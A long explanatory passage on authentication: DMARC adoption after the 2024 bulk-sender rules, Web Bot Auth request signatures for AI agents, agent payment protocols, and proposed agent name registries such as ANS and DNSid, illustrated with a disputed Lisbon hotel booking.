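The other evidence comes mostly from companies that sell email services. Validity, which sells software to email marketers, repeats Yahoo's report of a 70% increase in the use of authentication. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, counted 2.5 million domains that published new authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. Mailgun, an email-sending company, surveyed senders and found that 36.9% were not familiar with the new rules, though many of them may send too little mail for the rules to apply.

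Domain scans also show a large rise in DMARC records. In a study of the top million domains published in August 2026, Berezin, who works for an email marketing company, found that 458,467 had a DMARC record. That is about 46%, roughly double the share in May 2023. Berezin sees a jump in adoption when the Google and Yahoo rules arrived. But the owners of only 46.9% of the domains with a record asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. This share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days.

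Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules did not move domains from publishing a policy to enforcing one. This is too strong if it means that enforcement did not grow. About 215,000 of the top million domains now enforce a policy, nearly as many as had any DMARC record in May 2023, so the number that enforce has almost certainly grown. The scans can't show whether the rules caused this. The share of DMARC records that enforce can fall when new records with a policy of none outnumber new enforcing ones, even if no domain weakens its policy. Thirty days is also a short period, and the list of popular domains changes.

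### Why counts by message and by domain differ

A few large companies send a great deal of mail, while most domains send little or none. Suppose ten companies each send a million messages a day and 990 small domains send 100 each. If only the ten companies authenticate their mail, authentication covers 1% of domains but 99% of messages. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* similarly found that the largest mail providers authenticated their mail but many smaller servers did not. Certificate Transparency's coverage was also higher when measured by traffic than by website.

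The bulk-sender rules target the ten companies in this example, so they can greatly reduce unauthenticated mail without applying to most domains. Google's figures and Berezin's also measure different things. A message can pass SPF and DKIM regardless of its domain's DMARC policy, so a company that stops at p=none still helps lower Google's total.

A provider sorting incoming mail needs to know what share of legitimate messages it can authenticate. The count of domains is more useful to someone worried about impersonation, because a criminal can forge the name of a small hotel as easily as that of a large bank.

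### Why senders stop at p=none

The three providers accept a policy of none, and many domain owners publish only that minimum. Berezin found 58,064 domains with the same record, "v=DMARC1; p=none;", and another 32,682 with the same text minus the final semicolon. Together they make up about a fifth of the DMARC records in the scan. None contains an address for reports, so the domain owners don't learn how receivers handle mail sent in their name. Yahoo strongly recommends adding an address, but the example on Microsoft's help page leaves it out.

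Moving to quarantine or reject also puts the sender's genuine mail at risk. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a university administrator described departments that buy marketing tools without telling the central IT staff. The staff can't add services they don't know about to the university's records, so a reject policy might block genuine mail sent through them. Another administrator said domain owners fear they have forgotten something. The risk is greatest for large organisations, which send mail through many services, and for domains whose users post to mailing lists.

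The sender often gains little by taking this risk. The bulk-sender rules made a DMARC record worth having, because a company without one could lose support or deliveries. But providers offer no further reward for changing the policy from "none" to "reject". The stricter policy mainly protects people who might receive forged mail, most of whom use other companies' services. A bank or online shop has more reason to adopt it, since forged messages harm its own customers and reputation. The owner of a domain that sends no mail risks almost nothing by publishing a reject policy, but may see no reason to bother.

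In *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025), Microsoft told a reader who asked why it had not required quarantine or reject that it wanted to move towards stricter authentication "without causing major email disruptions". This caution is reasonable, given the trouble that Yahoo's reject policy caused in 2014. Some domains at p=none are also following the revised standard's advice about mailing lists, so a target of 100% enforcement would be a mistake.

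### The case for monitoring first

A domain owner who starts with a DMARC policy of none can use the reports to fix legitimate services before any receiver blocks their messages. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST recommended publishing this policy first, even before setting up SPF or DKIM. The American directive's deadlines followed the same order, with about nine months between the first records and the required move to reject.

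CISA's guidance also describes a cautious 13-step rollout from Google. A domain owner first monitors all mail, then asks receivers to quarantine 1% of failing messages, then 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. The owner then goes through the same percentages again, asking receivers to reject the messages instead. At each step, the owner can check the reports for missing mail. CISA calls p=none a temporary setting that is "only meaningful when coupled with reporting".

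The provider rules required the first step but set no deadline for the next. This avoided mass rejection of legitimate mail, but it let domain owners publish a record and forget about it. The federal experience suggests that a second deadline can work where an authority can check on each domain and help owners who get stuck. Mailbox providers would find that harder because they deal with millions of senders. They could still require a report address immediately without putting legitimate mail at risk.

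### Who reads the reports

Each participating mail provider normally sends the domain owner a DMARC aggregate report once a day. The report shows how many messages used the domain, whether SPF and DKIM passed and aligned, and which policy the receiver applied. The owner could hardly get this information otherwise since, as CISA puts it, attackers who spoof a domain "are not likely to copy you on the spoofed email".

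A second type, the failure report, goes out immediately after a message fails. It can include much of the message, which would help an investigator but might expose private correspondence. When CISA wrote its guidance, only a handful of providers sent these reports, and none was American. Microsoft sends aggregate reports from Outlook.com but has no plans to send failure reports.

Aggregate reports are better for fixing a domain's own settings than for catching a forger. CISA discourages agencies from analysing unauthorised senders in depth and suggests treating them as a reason to finish securing the domain. The reports go only to addresses the domain owner chooses, whereas anyone can read a certificate log. Like the logs, they are useful only if somebody reads them.

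Many domain owners pay a specialist company to interpret their reports. If the reports go to a different domain, that domain must publish a record agreeing to receive them. Otherwise, anyone could direct thousands of reports at a stranger. The American directive required agencies to copy their reports to a central government address. Britain's cybersecurity agency collects and interprets reports for public bodies free of charge. Mellafe credits this service with speeding up adoption.

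Small operators get less help. In a comment on Berezin's article, Sean Kamath, who runs a pair of mail servers for his family, wrote that he had considered a quarantine policy but had not set up a way to process the reports. He feared the stricter policy would worsen his existing delivery problems. Berezin replied that free software could handle the reports after an evening's work, and that quarantine was safer than it seemed for correctly authenticated mail.

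### The power of a few mailbox providers

Google and Microsoft together account for 38.6% of popular domains that accept mail. Proofpoint, the next largest company that Berezin could identify, has 1.9%. Jukka Ruohonen, a researcher who commented on the article, had measured Google and Microsoft's combined share at about 24% in November 2019, using a slightly different method.

These are the two companies' shares of organisations' mail, most of which their bulk-sender rules don't cover. Google's rules don't apply to messages received by its business customers, and Microsoft's cover only its consumer services. The providers' power over senders comes from personal accounts at Gmail, Outlook.com and Yahoo. An airline or online shop can't tell its customers to use a different mailbox, so it has to follow all three sets of rules.

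The same power allowed the providers to succeed where years of published standards had not. Much of a sender's work for one provider also satisfies the others, and smaller mail services benefit from the signatures without making demands of their own. But the providers can change the terms without agreement from senders or the IETF. Google gave bulk senders about four months' notice before the first errors, while Microsoft gave them 33 days. One sender complained under Microsoft's announcement about an "absurdly short timeframe". Microsoft had explained that it was exempting business customers because their complex mail systems "can break DMARC", and the sender pointed out that companies sending mail have complex systems too.

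Recipients can also lose mail they want. In a comment on Microsoft's announcement, a customer described buying event tickets with an old personal address that forwards to Outlook.com. Two messages arrived, but the one needed to open the ticket app never did, and the customer suspected that Outlook.com had rejected it. This is one unconfirmed account, but forwarding does break SPF, and Microsoft requires SPF to pass. Microsoft recommended ARC for forwarded mail, but two IETF participants have since proposed retiring it. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from its alignment rule.

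A bulk sender's From domain now has to align with either SPF or DKIM, but Google thinks it will probably require both eventually for mail sent directly to Gmail. Companies that send through outside services would then have to configure each service to use their own domain in both the envelope sender and the signature.

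## Signed requests from AI agents: Web Bot Auth and agent payments

Mailbox providers could refuse unauthenticated mail because senders already had standards for authenticating it, but websites have no finished standard for authenticating visits from AI agents. The leading candidate is Web Bot Auth, a protocol that lets an automated program sign its requests to websites, much as a mail server signs messages with DKIM. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta now sign at least some of their agents' requests, although the IETF is still working on the draft.

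### Copied names and shared addresses

A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser or bot, but any program can send any text. *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says* (Rijo, 2026) reports how little effort it takes to impersonate the program that collects pages for Google's search engine. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that even an honest agent may need to give a browser's name if it controls an ordinary browser such as Chromium, because some pages may not display properly otherwise.

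A website can instead compare the visitor's IP address with a list that the agent's operator publishes. An address is harder to fake, but it may identify only the cloud company that owns it, because cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers and reassign them over time. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. An operator's users may also share addresses. Google warns that its agents send many users' requests from the same pool, so a site that limits requests per address may block legitimate customers.

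The IETF (2025) minutes of a July meeting in Madrid describe the work this creates for websites. Chris Needham of the BBC reported that bots made 23% of requests to bbc.com. Few of the bots published their network details, and their addresses and user-agent strings kept changing. Vercel, which hosts websites, was verifying more than 100 bots by a mixture of methods. An operator could avoid both problems by agreeing on a password with each site, but an agent may visit any site on the web, so its operator can't set up passwords with all of them.

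At the same meeting Mark Nottingham, then presenting for Cloudflare, put non-human traffic from outside browsers at 30%. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) puts machines' share of requests at 57.4%. The two figures are probably based on different definitions, so they don't show how fast the share is growing. Both also count search crawlers, scrapers and other bots together with agents that act for a person, so they are poor guides to the amount of traffic from agents like the one in the Lisbon booking.

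### One booking request, step by step

Suppose the company that runs the Lisbon sub-agent owns the domain travel-assistant.example. It generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at a fixed path on that domain. When the sub-agent books the room, it adds three headers to the request, which are lines sent before the content. The key's ID and the signature are shortened here.

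```
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travel-assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
    keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNFx5...:
```

Signature-Agent gives the address where the hotel can find the public key. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the agent signed, the times when the signature begins and expires (in seconds since 1970), and the ID of the key. The ID is a hash of the key, so the operator can't choose it. The tag in Signature-Input stops a site from confusing this signature with one made for another purpose. The last header, Signature, contains the signature.

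The agent's software doesn't sign the whole request. It assembles a short text from the parts listed in Signature-Input and signs that:

```
"@authority": hotel.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://travel-assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
    keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

"Authority" here means the domain the agent is contacting. The agent doesn't send this text separately, because the hotel can rebuild it from the request. The hotel then checks the request as follows.

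1. The hotel's software reads the three headers, checks the tag and confirms that the signature has not expired.
2. It looks for a saved copy of the key with that ID from that particular address. If it has none, it fetches the directory from travel-assistant.example over an encrypted connection, without following redirects.
3. It rebuilds the signed text and checks the signature against the key.
4. It classes the request as verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means that it lacked the information to decide, for instance because the directory was offline.
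5. The hotel decides whether to accept the booking, ask for more proof or refuse.

The second step has to match both the address and the key. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key at fraud.example and visit the hotel once to get the key saved. The fraudster could then sign another request with the same key but name travel-assistant.example as the source. If the hotel searched its saved keys by ID alone, it would find the key, accept the signature and blame the travel company. The travel company could not detect this because the hotel would never have contacted the company's directory.

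The hotel can run these checks itself or leave them to a content delivery network in front of its site. Most deployments use the network, according to Rijo. One network can fetch an operator's key once and use it for thousands of sites, just as one certificate authority could add SCTs for all its customers.

### What the signature leaves out

The signature in this example covers the hotel's domain but not the page requested or the content of the booking. Anyone who obtains the headers could attach them to a different request to the same hotel until the signature expires. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders on the network, but a company that relays the request could copy them, and so could anyone with access to server logs that record them. An agent can reduce this risk by signing more of the request.

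| Parts the agent signs | What a copied signature could accompany before it expires |
|---|---|
| Domain only, the minimum | Any request to hotel.example |
| Domain, method and path | Any booking sent to the same page |
| Domain, method, path and a hash of the content | The same booking, sent again |

For the last option, the agent sends a hash of the request's body in the Content-Digest header and includes that header in the signature. Meunier and Major chose not to require this. Most automated requests only fetch a page and have no body, and the rule would prevent agents from sending content while they are still producing it.

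The choice matters for the Lisbon dispute because the room type and the price of €940 are in the request body. With a minimal signature, the hotel can show that somebody with the travel company's key addressed a request to hotel.example during that minute, but not what the agent ordered. Even if the signature covers the body, the hotel can use it months later only if it has kept the request and the public key, because operators remove old keys from their directories.

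Even if the whole request is signed, somebody can send the same booking twice. Giving the signature a short lifetime limits the time in which this can happen. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A site can also ask the agent to include a nonce, a value meant for use only once, and refuse any request that repeats it. But every server that handles the site's traffic would have to share a record of used nonces. Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces, so it relies on the short lifetime.

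In October 2025 Patton wrote to the group responsible for the underlying signature standard that he and Jonathan Hoyland, both Cloudflare engineers, feared the method "may be insufficient" for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. In the current draft, signatures are independent of the connection, so they can pass through proxies and reach the website intact.

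A stolen key is a bigger problem than a copied signature, because the thief can use it to sign new requests. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for websites to refresh their saved copies, which can take up to a day in the draft's example. Until then, the hotel would attribute the thief's bookings to the travel company.

### A web address, not a person or a running copy

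A verified signature links the request to the web address where the hotel found the key. It establishes "nothing about who operates the Agent", in Meunier and Major's words. In practice the address will often lead to the operator, because whoever controls travel-assistant.example published the key there. The hotel can contact the domain's owner or refuse its future requests. But a dishonest owner can abandon the domain and register another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

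The draft deliberately leaves users out so that websites can't track people by their keys. It recommends keys that stand for a company, role or product, and warns against long-lived unique identifiers. An agent can sign additional headers, so the travel company could include an instance number, but the hotel would still have to trust the company's records.

The key may not even belong to the company whose agent made the booking. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs browser traffic with its own key, though Amazon plans separate keys for customers. A hotel that verifies such a request learns that it came through Amazon, but only Amazon can tell which customer was responsible. SPF has the same limitation when a record covers a large mail provider's servers.

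Web Bot Auth allows more than one signature on a request, which could help. In an example in the draft, Alice's agent uses a browser that another company hosts. The agent signs its request, and the hosted browser adds a signature that also covers the agent's. The website can see that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. It can't conclude that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, because the draft leaves delegation to a future specification. David Schinazi, one of the working group's chairs, explained in Madrid that the designers intended the last agent in a longer chain to identify itself. The Lisbon hotel would therefore learn about the sub-agent but not necessarily about the assistant that started it.

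Cloudflare has since begun to address this gap. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) observes that websites see intermediaries that hide the users behind them, and introduces a collaborative effort to identify and manage such traffic safely.

### Slow progress at the IETF

At the Madrid meeting in July 2025, 120 participants said the IETF was the right place for the work and one said it was not. The IETF approved a charter on 23 October. Under the plan on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group would send its main specifications by April 2026, and a guide for operators by August, to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards.

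The agreement lasted less than two weeks. At the group's meeting in Montréal on 4 November, several experienced participants asked what problem it was trying to solve, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss that question. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without identifying particular bots, because he worried that identification could threaten anonymous browsing. Alissa Cooper asked whether a bot's identity was only a poor stand-in for its behaviour. By the end, Schinazi conceded that the chairs had perhaps moved too fast and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter, according to the IETF (2025) minutes.

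The group was still discussing use cases at its meeting on 13 April 2026 (IETF, 2026) and missed that month's deadline for the specifications. On 1 September it adopted Meunier and Major's draft as a working-group document. The draft is now the group's starting point, but it is not an approved standard. The August deadline had also passed by then, and the group's page listed no document for either deadline. The draft expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

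Cloudflare began accepting Web Bot Auth signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, before the IETF had a working group. Chrome first enforced Certificate Transparency about a year and a half after its specification was published, whereas operators are already signing live traffic with Web Bot Auth while its specification is still changing. The format of the Signature-Agent header has already changed once, and the draft allows websites to accept the old format because some agents still send it.

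### Who signs and who checks

Rijo lists several companies that had adopted Web Bot Auth by September 2026. Meta adopted it later. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for other companies' agents, announced its support in partnership with Cloudflare.

| Company | Traffic it signs | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from the ChatGPT agent | No figure for the share signed |
| Google | Requests from Google-Agent, which acts for users | Only a subset, as an experiment |
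| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore | One service key; customer keys planned |
| Meta | Requests from the Muse assistant and a search crawler | Relatively few requests; no public announcement |
| Browserbase | Browsing by its customers' agents | The signature comes from the hosting company |

Meta's case shows how hard adoption can be to measure from outside. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) describes a LinkedIn post by Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome. Segura noticed that requests from Muse, a personal assistant that browses and shops for its users from cloud servers, had carried signatures since around 12 October 2026. Muse had not previously identified itself, so shops had found it hard to tell from an impostor. At the end of that month, Meta's public documentation still described only checks by IP address,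 and "testing" was Segura's interpretation.

Segura wrote that DataDome still saw only "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, and concluded that websites still need to examine a visitor's software for other clues. His employer sells that kind of detection, but Google gave similar advice. In November 2026 it told websites to check a visitor's user-agent string and IP address first, and then the signature "if provided". Google cannot reasonably ask sites to reject unsigned visitors that claim to be its agent, because many of them are genuine.

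On the receiving side, Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. DataDome has added support for Meta's signatures, and HUMAN Security, another bot-detection company, built tools around OpenAI's. Vercel, the online shop platform Shopify and the login company Stytch also support the protocol. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states, without naming them, that the major content delivery networks, firewalls and bot-detection services support it. Support means only that a product can check a signature, and the websites behind it may do nothing with the result.

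Coverage is therefore uncertain among both agents and websites. Google doesn't say how large its subset is, and Segura gave no count or percentage for Meta. A website would need to know what share of legitimate agent requests carry a signature, but these companies report only that they have started signing. None of the adoption reports includes the share of websites that treat signed requests differently. Google and Cloudflare could measure much of this, as Google did for Certificate Transparency through Chrome.

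Meunier and Major write that a website learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether it is a person or a program. Their draft gives websites no grounds to treat such requests worse. That is right while few agents sign, but the earlier booking-site calculation suggests that it would change if nearly all honest agents did.

Operators have an immediate reason to sign their agents' requests, because many websites now block agents by mistake, and a blocked agent can't finish a purchase. Google advises sites to let verified requests skip the puzzles meant to stop bots, both on the home page and when searching, filling a basket or booking. The first operators to sign can benefit as soon as a few large networks check signatures, whereas the first sites to use Certificate Transparency gained little until browsers required it.

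### Paying through an agent

A signed request shows the hotel which domain the sub-agent came from. To settle the disputed €940 charge, the hotel and the traveller's bank also need to know whose card the agent was using and what the traveller had agreed to. Rijo recounts that Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare in October 2025 to build Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank later completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

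Visa's protocol uses the signature's tag to show whether the agent is only browsing or ready to pay. The agent can also send signed information that helps the shop recognise the customer, along with details of the payment. The hotel could therefore connect the sub-agent's visit to the traveller's account, which Web Bot Auth doesn't let it do. But the hotel still couldn't tell from this that the traveller had set a limit of €600 and asked for a refundable room.

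Mastercard's scheme works mainly by replacing the card number with a token that belongs to a particular agent and that the customer has consented to. If the sub-agent pays with such a token, the bank can see which agent made the payment. A copied token should also be much less useful to a thief than the card number. The stored card in the Lisbon example offers neither advantage, because a payment with it looks the same whether the traveller, the assistant or a thief enters the number.

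Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, comes closest to recording the traveller's instructions. It uses signed statements called mandates. When customers are present, they approve a mandate for a specific basket and price. When they want the agent to buy something later, they sign a mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price. In the Lisbon case, the traveller could sign a mandate for "three nights, refundable, no more than €600". That signature would prevent the company behind the assistant from quietly rewriting the instruction after the dispute began.

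None of these signatures can decide by itself who bears the loss. That depends on the card network's dispute rules, the contracts between the companies and consumer law. They do change what each party can prove:

- If the traveller signed a mandate for €600 and the agent paid €940, the traveller has strong evidence that the agent went beyond its authority.
- If the traveller approved the €940 basket, the hotel has strong evidence of consent, even if the traveller didn't read it carefully.
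- If the hotel has only a valid request signature, it can show that a known agent came, but not that the traveller wanted the room.

Better evidence can therefore hurt customers as well as help them. A customer who reports a card payment as unauthorised will have a weaker case if the bank can see that the customer's own agent made it with a token the customer approved. The dispute over the agent's mistake is then between the customer and the agent's operator, and none of the three schemes compels that operator to pay. A mandate can also omit a condition the customer wanted. If the assistant left out the word "refundable" when it prepared the text for signing, the traveller's signature would confirm the wrong instruction.

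### Gatekeepers for bots

If websites admit signed agents and obstruct the rest, whoever decides which signatures to accept gains power over the web's automated visitors. The working group's *DRAFT Charter* called for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and sites, and warned against any new "choke points" around bots' identity. In the milder approved text, the group promises to consider the added burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks", and to address the effects on the openness of the web.

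In Montréal, Daniel Gillmor illustrated the risk with an example. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, might send a bot to find out what prices a shop offers anonymous customers. If the shop can force the bot to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it better prices. Samuel Schlesinger found the example "very compelling". Gillmor also expected the contest between websites and disguised bots to continue whatever the IETF did, so Web Bot Auth would mainly create "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Cooper agreed that commercial companies would cope, and wanted the group to concentrate on independent operators who might not.

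Cloudflare's programme partly supports the objection. It has one category for verified bots and, since August 2025, another for signed agents, which act at the direction of individual users. Lee's *The age of agents* presents the verified bots programme as a way to vet bots that are open about who they are and what they do. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the signatures but criticises the list built on them. To be listed, an operator has to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and it can lose its place if its traffic drops. The article calls this both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for everyone else.

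A volume threshold is hardest on the operators Cooper had in mind. A researcher who checks a few hundred prices a month can sign every request correctly and still send too little traffic to be listed. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in recognising bots. On the day it began accepting signatures from verified bots, it launched a trial of a service that lets websites charge crawlers for access, which requires identifying the crawler.

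The designers reply that the protocol itself does not restrict who can take part. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, and any website can check it without an account, a fee or a prior agreement with the operator. Publishing a key should cost a small operator less than buying a block of IP addresses. Meunier told the Montréal meeting that he and his colleagues also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. Nottingham had said in Madrid that the work should not make it harder to introduce new bots, and that small sites should be able to afford it.

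This lets a newcomer prove its identity but does little to get it accepted. The Lisbon hotel can verify a newcomer's signature as easily as Google's, but the signature identifies a domain the hotel has never heard of. The hotel will probably leave the decision to its content delivery network, whose list of approved agents then matters more than the openness of the protocol. Nottingham acknowledged in Montréal that reputation builds up over time and could concentrate traffic among established bots. John Levine, who also co-wrote the revised DMARC standard, was reminded of email, where reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades. New mail domains already have the same difficulty getting accepted.

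*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different approach, in which a website can admit bots it wants, and limit how many requests they make, without tying a request to a specific sender. The July agenda gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026). The anonymous approach would suit the Consumer Reports bot much better. But a hotel that relied on it alone could not trace the €940 booking to the company that ran the sub-agent.

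## Registries that name AI agents

With Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes a key on its own website without needing anyone's approval. The hotel in the Lisbon booking can check the signature, but no outside party has verified the operator's claim to the name or kept a record of who has used it. A registry can do both. Companies that sell domain names and certificates propose agent registries built on the domain name system. China has built a national system in which state bodies issue the names and keep the records linking each agent to a person.

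### Registering one agent

The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives each agent a name based on a domain. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) begins with a payment agent deciding whether to wire $50,000 to an agent that claims to belong to a supplier. An ordinary web certificate doesn't prove that claim, because a fraudster can get one for a look-alike domain.

In ANS, a registration authority checks who controls a domain, arranges certificates and records the registration in a transparency log. Suppose the travel company runs its booking sub-agent at booking.travel-assistant.example and is about to release version 1.4.0. The agent's full name will be:

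```
ans://v1.4.0.booking.travel-assistant.example
```

Registration then takes six steps.

1. The company sends the authority the domain, the version number, at least one address where the agent accepts connections, and a request for an identity certificate. The company generates the keys itself, and the private keys never reach the authority.
2. The company proves that it controls the domain by publishing a value the authority has chosen, either in the domain name system (DNS) or on its website.
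3. The authority arranges two certificates. A public certificate authority issues the server certificate, which covers the domain and can stay the same from one version to the next. A private certificate authority issues the identity certificate, which contains the full name with the version number.
4. The authority signs a record of the registration and submits it to the log. After that, it can add new entries but cannot change this one.
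5. The company installs the certificates and publishes several DNS records, one of which points to the log entry.
6. The log supplies a receipt, which proves that the entry is in the log. The company can attach it to a file describing the agent, so that others can check it without contacting the log.

The receipt is stronger evidence than an SCT, which is only a log's promise to include a certificate. The second certificate is necessary because industry rules bar public certificate authorities from putting ans:// names in server certificates.

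Every change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number, identity certificate and log entry. Because even a one-line fix requires these steps, ANS provides software that completes them with a single command.

### What the other agent checks

If the hotel also has a registered agent to take bookings, each side presents a certificate when the sub-agent connects. The hotel checks the sub-agent's identity certificate against the private authority's root certificate, which the hotel must already have installed, and learns the sub-agent's full name and version. The sub-agent can check the hotel's agent at any of three levels.

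| Level | What the sub-agent checks | Could an unregistered agent pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate is valid | Yes, with an ordinary web certificate |
| Silver | The certificate also matches a fingerprint in a signed DNS record | Yes, if its operator publishes that record |
| Gold | The log also contains the registration | No |

The sub-agent's operator chooses the level. Under the draft, if the sub-agent cannot reach the log and has no attached receipt, it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who blocked access to the log could therefore get an unlogged agent accepted. GoDaddy's *ans-sdk-rust*, a software library for making these checks, is stricter and by default rejects the connection after any error, though developers can let it use saved results for a limited time.

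### A declared version, not the running software

ANS records which version an operator declared and when, but not whether the operator is running it. Sine (2026) claims in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that businesses can verify whether an agent's "software matches its registered version". Sine is the chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates. Courtney and colleagues, however, list checks on running software as future work. Their monitoring service compares an agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but doesn't inspect the code. An operator could change the sub-agent's system prompt without registering a new version, and the certificate would still be valid.

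Sine also imagines a supplier that buys a procurement agent and quietly makes it favour the supplier's products, while the domain and software stay the same. ANS could detect this if the domain's registration data showed a new owner, since the authority must then revoke the old registration. But a supplier that bought the whole company might leave that data unchanged.

Registration doesn't prevent look-alike domains either. The fraudster in the $50,000 example controls the look-alike domain, so they can pass the same test as the real supplier and get a log entry too. ANS allows but doesn't require an operator to add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for an organisation. This would help distinguish the two if somebody verified it. The log gives the real supplier a chance to find the impostor if it searches for similar names.

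In the Lisbon dispute, ANS would give the hotel the operator's domain and the declared version. Every running copy of version 1.4.0 has the same name, so the hotel still couldn't tell which instance made the booking. The traveller's €600 limit would have to be in a separate delegation token. But the log would preserve the history of the name, and the authority could revoke a stolen certificate, which Web Bot Auth cannot do. Courtney and colleagues want a revocation to appear within five minutes in the records that clients consult.

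### ANS joins the Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it planned to take on ANS. It launched the project on 10 November. A technical steering committee now develops the seven-document specification, and the Linux Foundation says eleven organisations support the project. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Linux 基金會推 AI 代理身分標準 攜手 11 家科技巨頭防偽冒* (2026), names nine of them, including GoDaddy, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Salesforce and a division of Cisco.

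The move ended a few companies' control of ANS but did not make it an internet standard. The April draft was an independent submission to the IETF, not the work of an IETF group, and it expired on 15 October. Agent Name Service's site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the published specifications as drafts under active development. Working software does exist. According to It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, GoDaddy built its version on the service that already handles more than 100 million active certificates.

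GoDaddy reported in April that agents from outside the company numbered "in the thousands" in ANS, according to TheDomains' *GoDaddy Q1 2026 earnings report* (2026). This figure counts registrations and doesn't measure coverage or show how many services refuse unregistered agents.

The number is small compared with the industry's forecasts. In *ANS*, a GoDaddy presentation to companies in the domain business, Bladel (2026) forecast more than a billion agents on the internet by 2030. Courtney and colleagues set a capacity target of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registration authority, or about 8.8 million a year. At that rate, about 114 authorities would need a year to register a billion agents, not counting registrations for new versions. However, many of those agents may be copies that can share a name, and the design allows for many authorities.

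### DNSid and the accountable registrant

DNSid, another domain-based proposal, focuses on identifying who is accountable for an agent, even after the agent stops running. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor needs to know who was responsible, which key was valid at the time and whether anyone had revoked the agent.

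Each agent has a domain name with a DNS record under the label "_dnsid". The record gives the domain of the accountable party and points to the agent's keys, its current status and its history in an append-only log. The accountable party is whoever registered that domain, and it must be a real person or organisation, not another agent. Both the accountable party's key and the agent's key must sign the first log entry. This makes it hard for a company to claim somebody else's agent or to pass off its own agent as another company's.

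Operators that use Web Bot Auth remove old keys from their directories, but DNSid's log would let the Lisbon hotel recover the key that was valid on the day of the booking, even if the dispute lasted a long time. If a platform runs agents for many customers, though, under DNSid the platform is accountable and has to identify the customer from its own records. Ihsanullah also allows the log to be private, in which case outsiders could not search it for false entries the way site owners can search certificate logs.

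DNSid comes from Innovation Labs, a division of Identity Digital. Identity Digital runs or controls 271 top-level domains, the endings of web addresses such as .news, according to *Who owns that AI agent?* (Agentic Web News, 2026). Allie Kline, the interim head of Innovation Labs, told Agentic Web News that the division hoped to win over large technology companies, regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals, standards bodies, and governments. In July, Innovation Labs recruited Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, to its advisory council (Constantin, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, 2026). DNSid remains an individual's draft at the IETF, and participation is voluntary for both operators and relying parties.

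### A DMARC-style record for agents

DigiCert proposes a closer copy of email authentication. Dickson, Rodriguez and Trinidad (2026), in *The Domain Is the Root of Trust*, a paper from the research firm IDC that DigiCert hosts on its site, describe the design. The travel company would publish a record at _agentpolicy.travel-assistant.example that lists its agents, the authority that issues their credentials and what the agents may do, such as read data but not change it. When an agent arrives at another company, a gateway in front of that company's systems looks up the record. It checks that:

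- DigiCert's certificate authority signed the agent's credential;
- the record permits the access the agent is requesting;
- the agent's "passport", a signed token, is valid and has not expired.

If any check fails, the gateway ends the session and logs the event. The same system can also stop an agent from connecting to a forbidden domain by blocking the DNS lookup.

The first check differs from the email model because it requires DigiCert's signature, whereas a domain owner can create DKIM keys without any company's approval. The penalty is also harsher, since the only policy Dickson and colleagues describe is to end the session. They describe no monitoring stage like DMARC's "none" policy.

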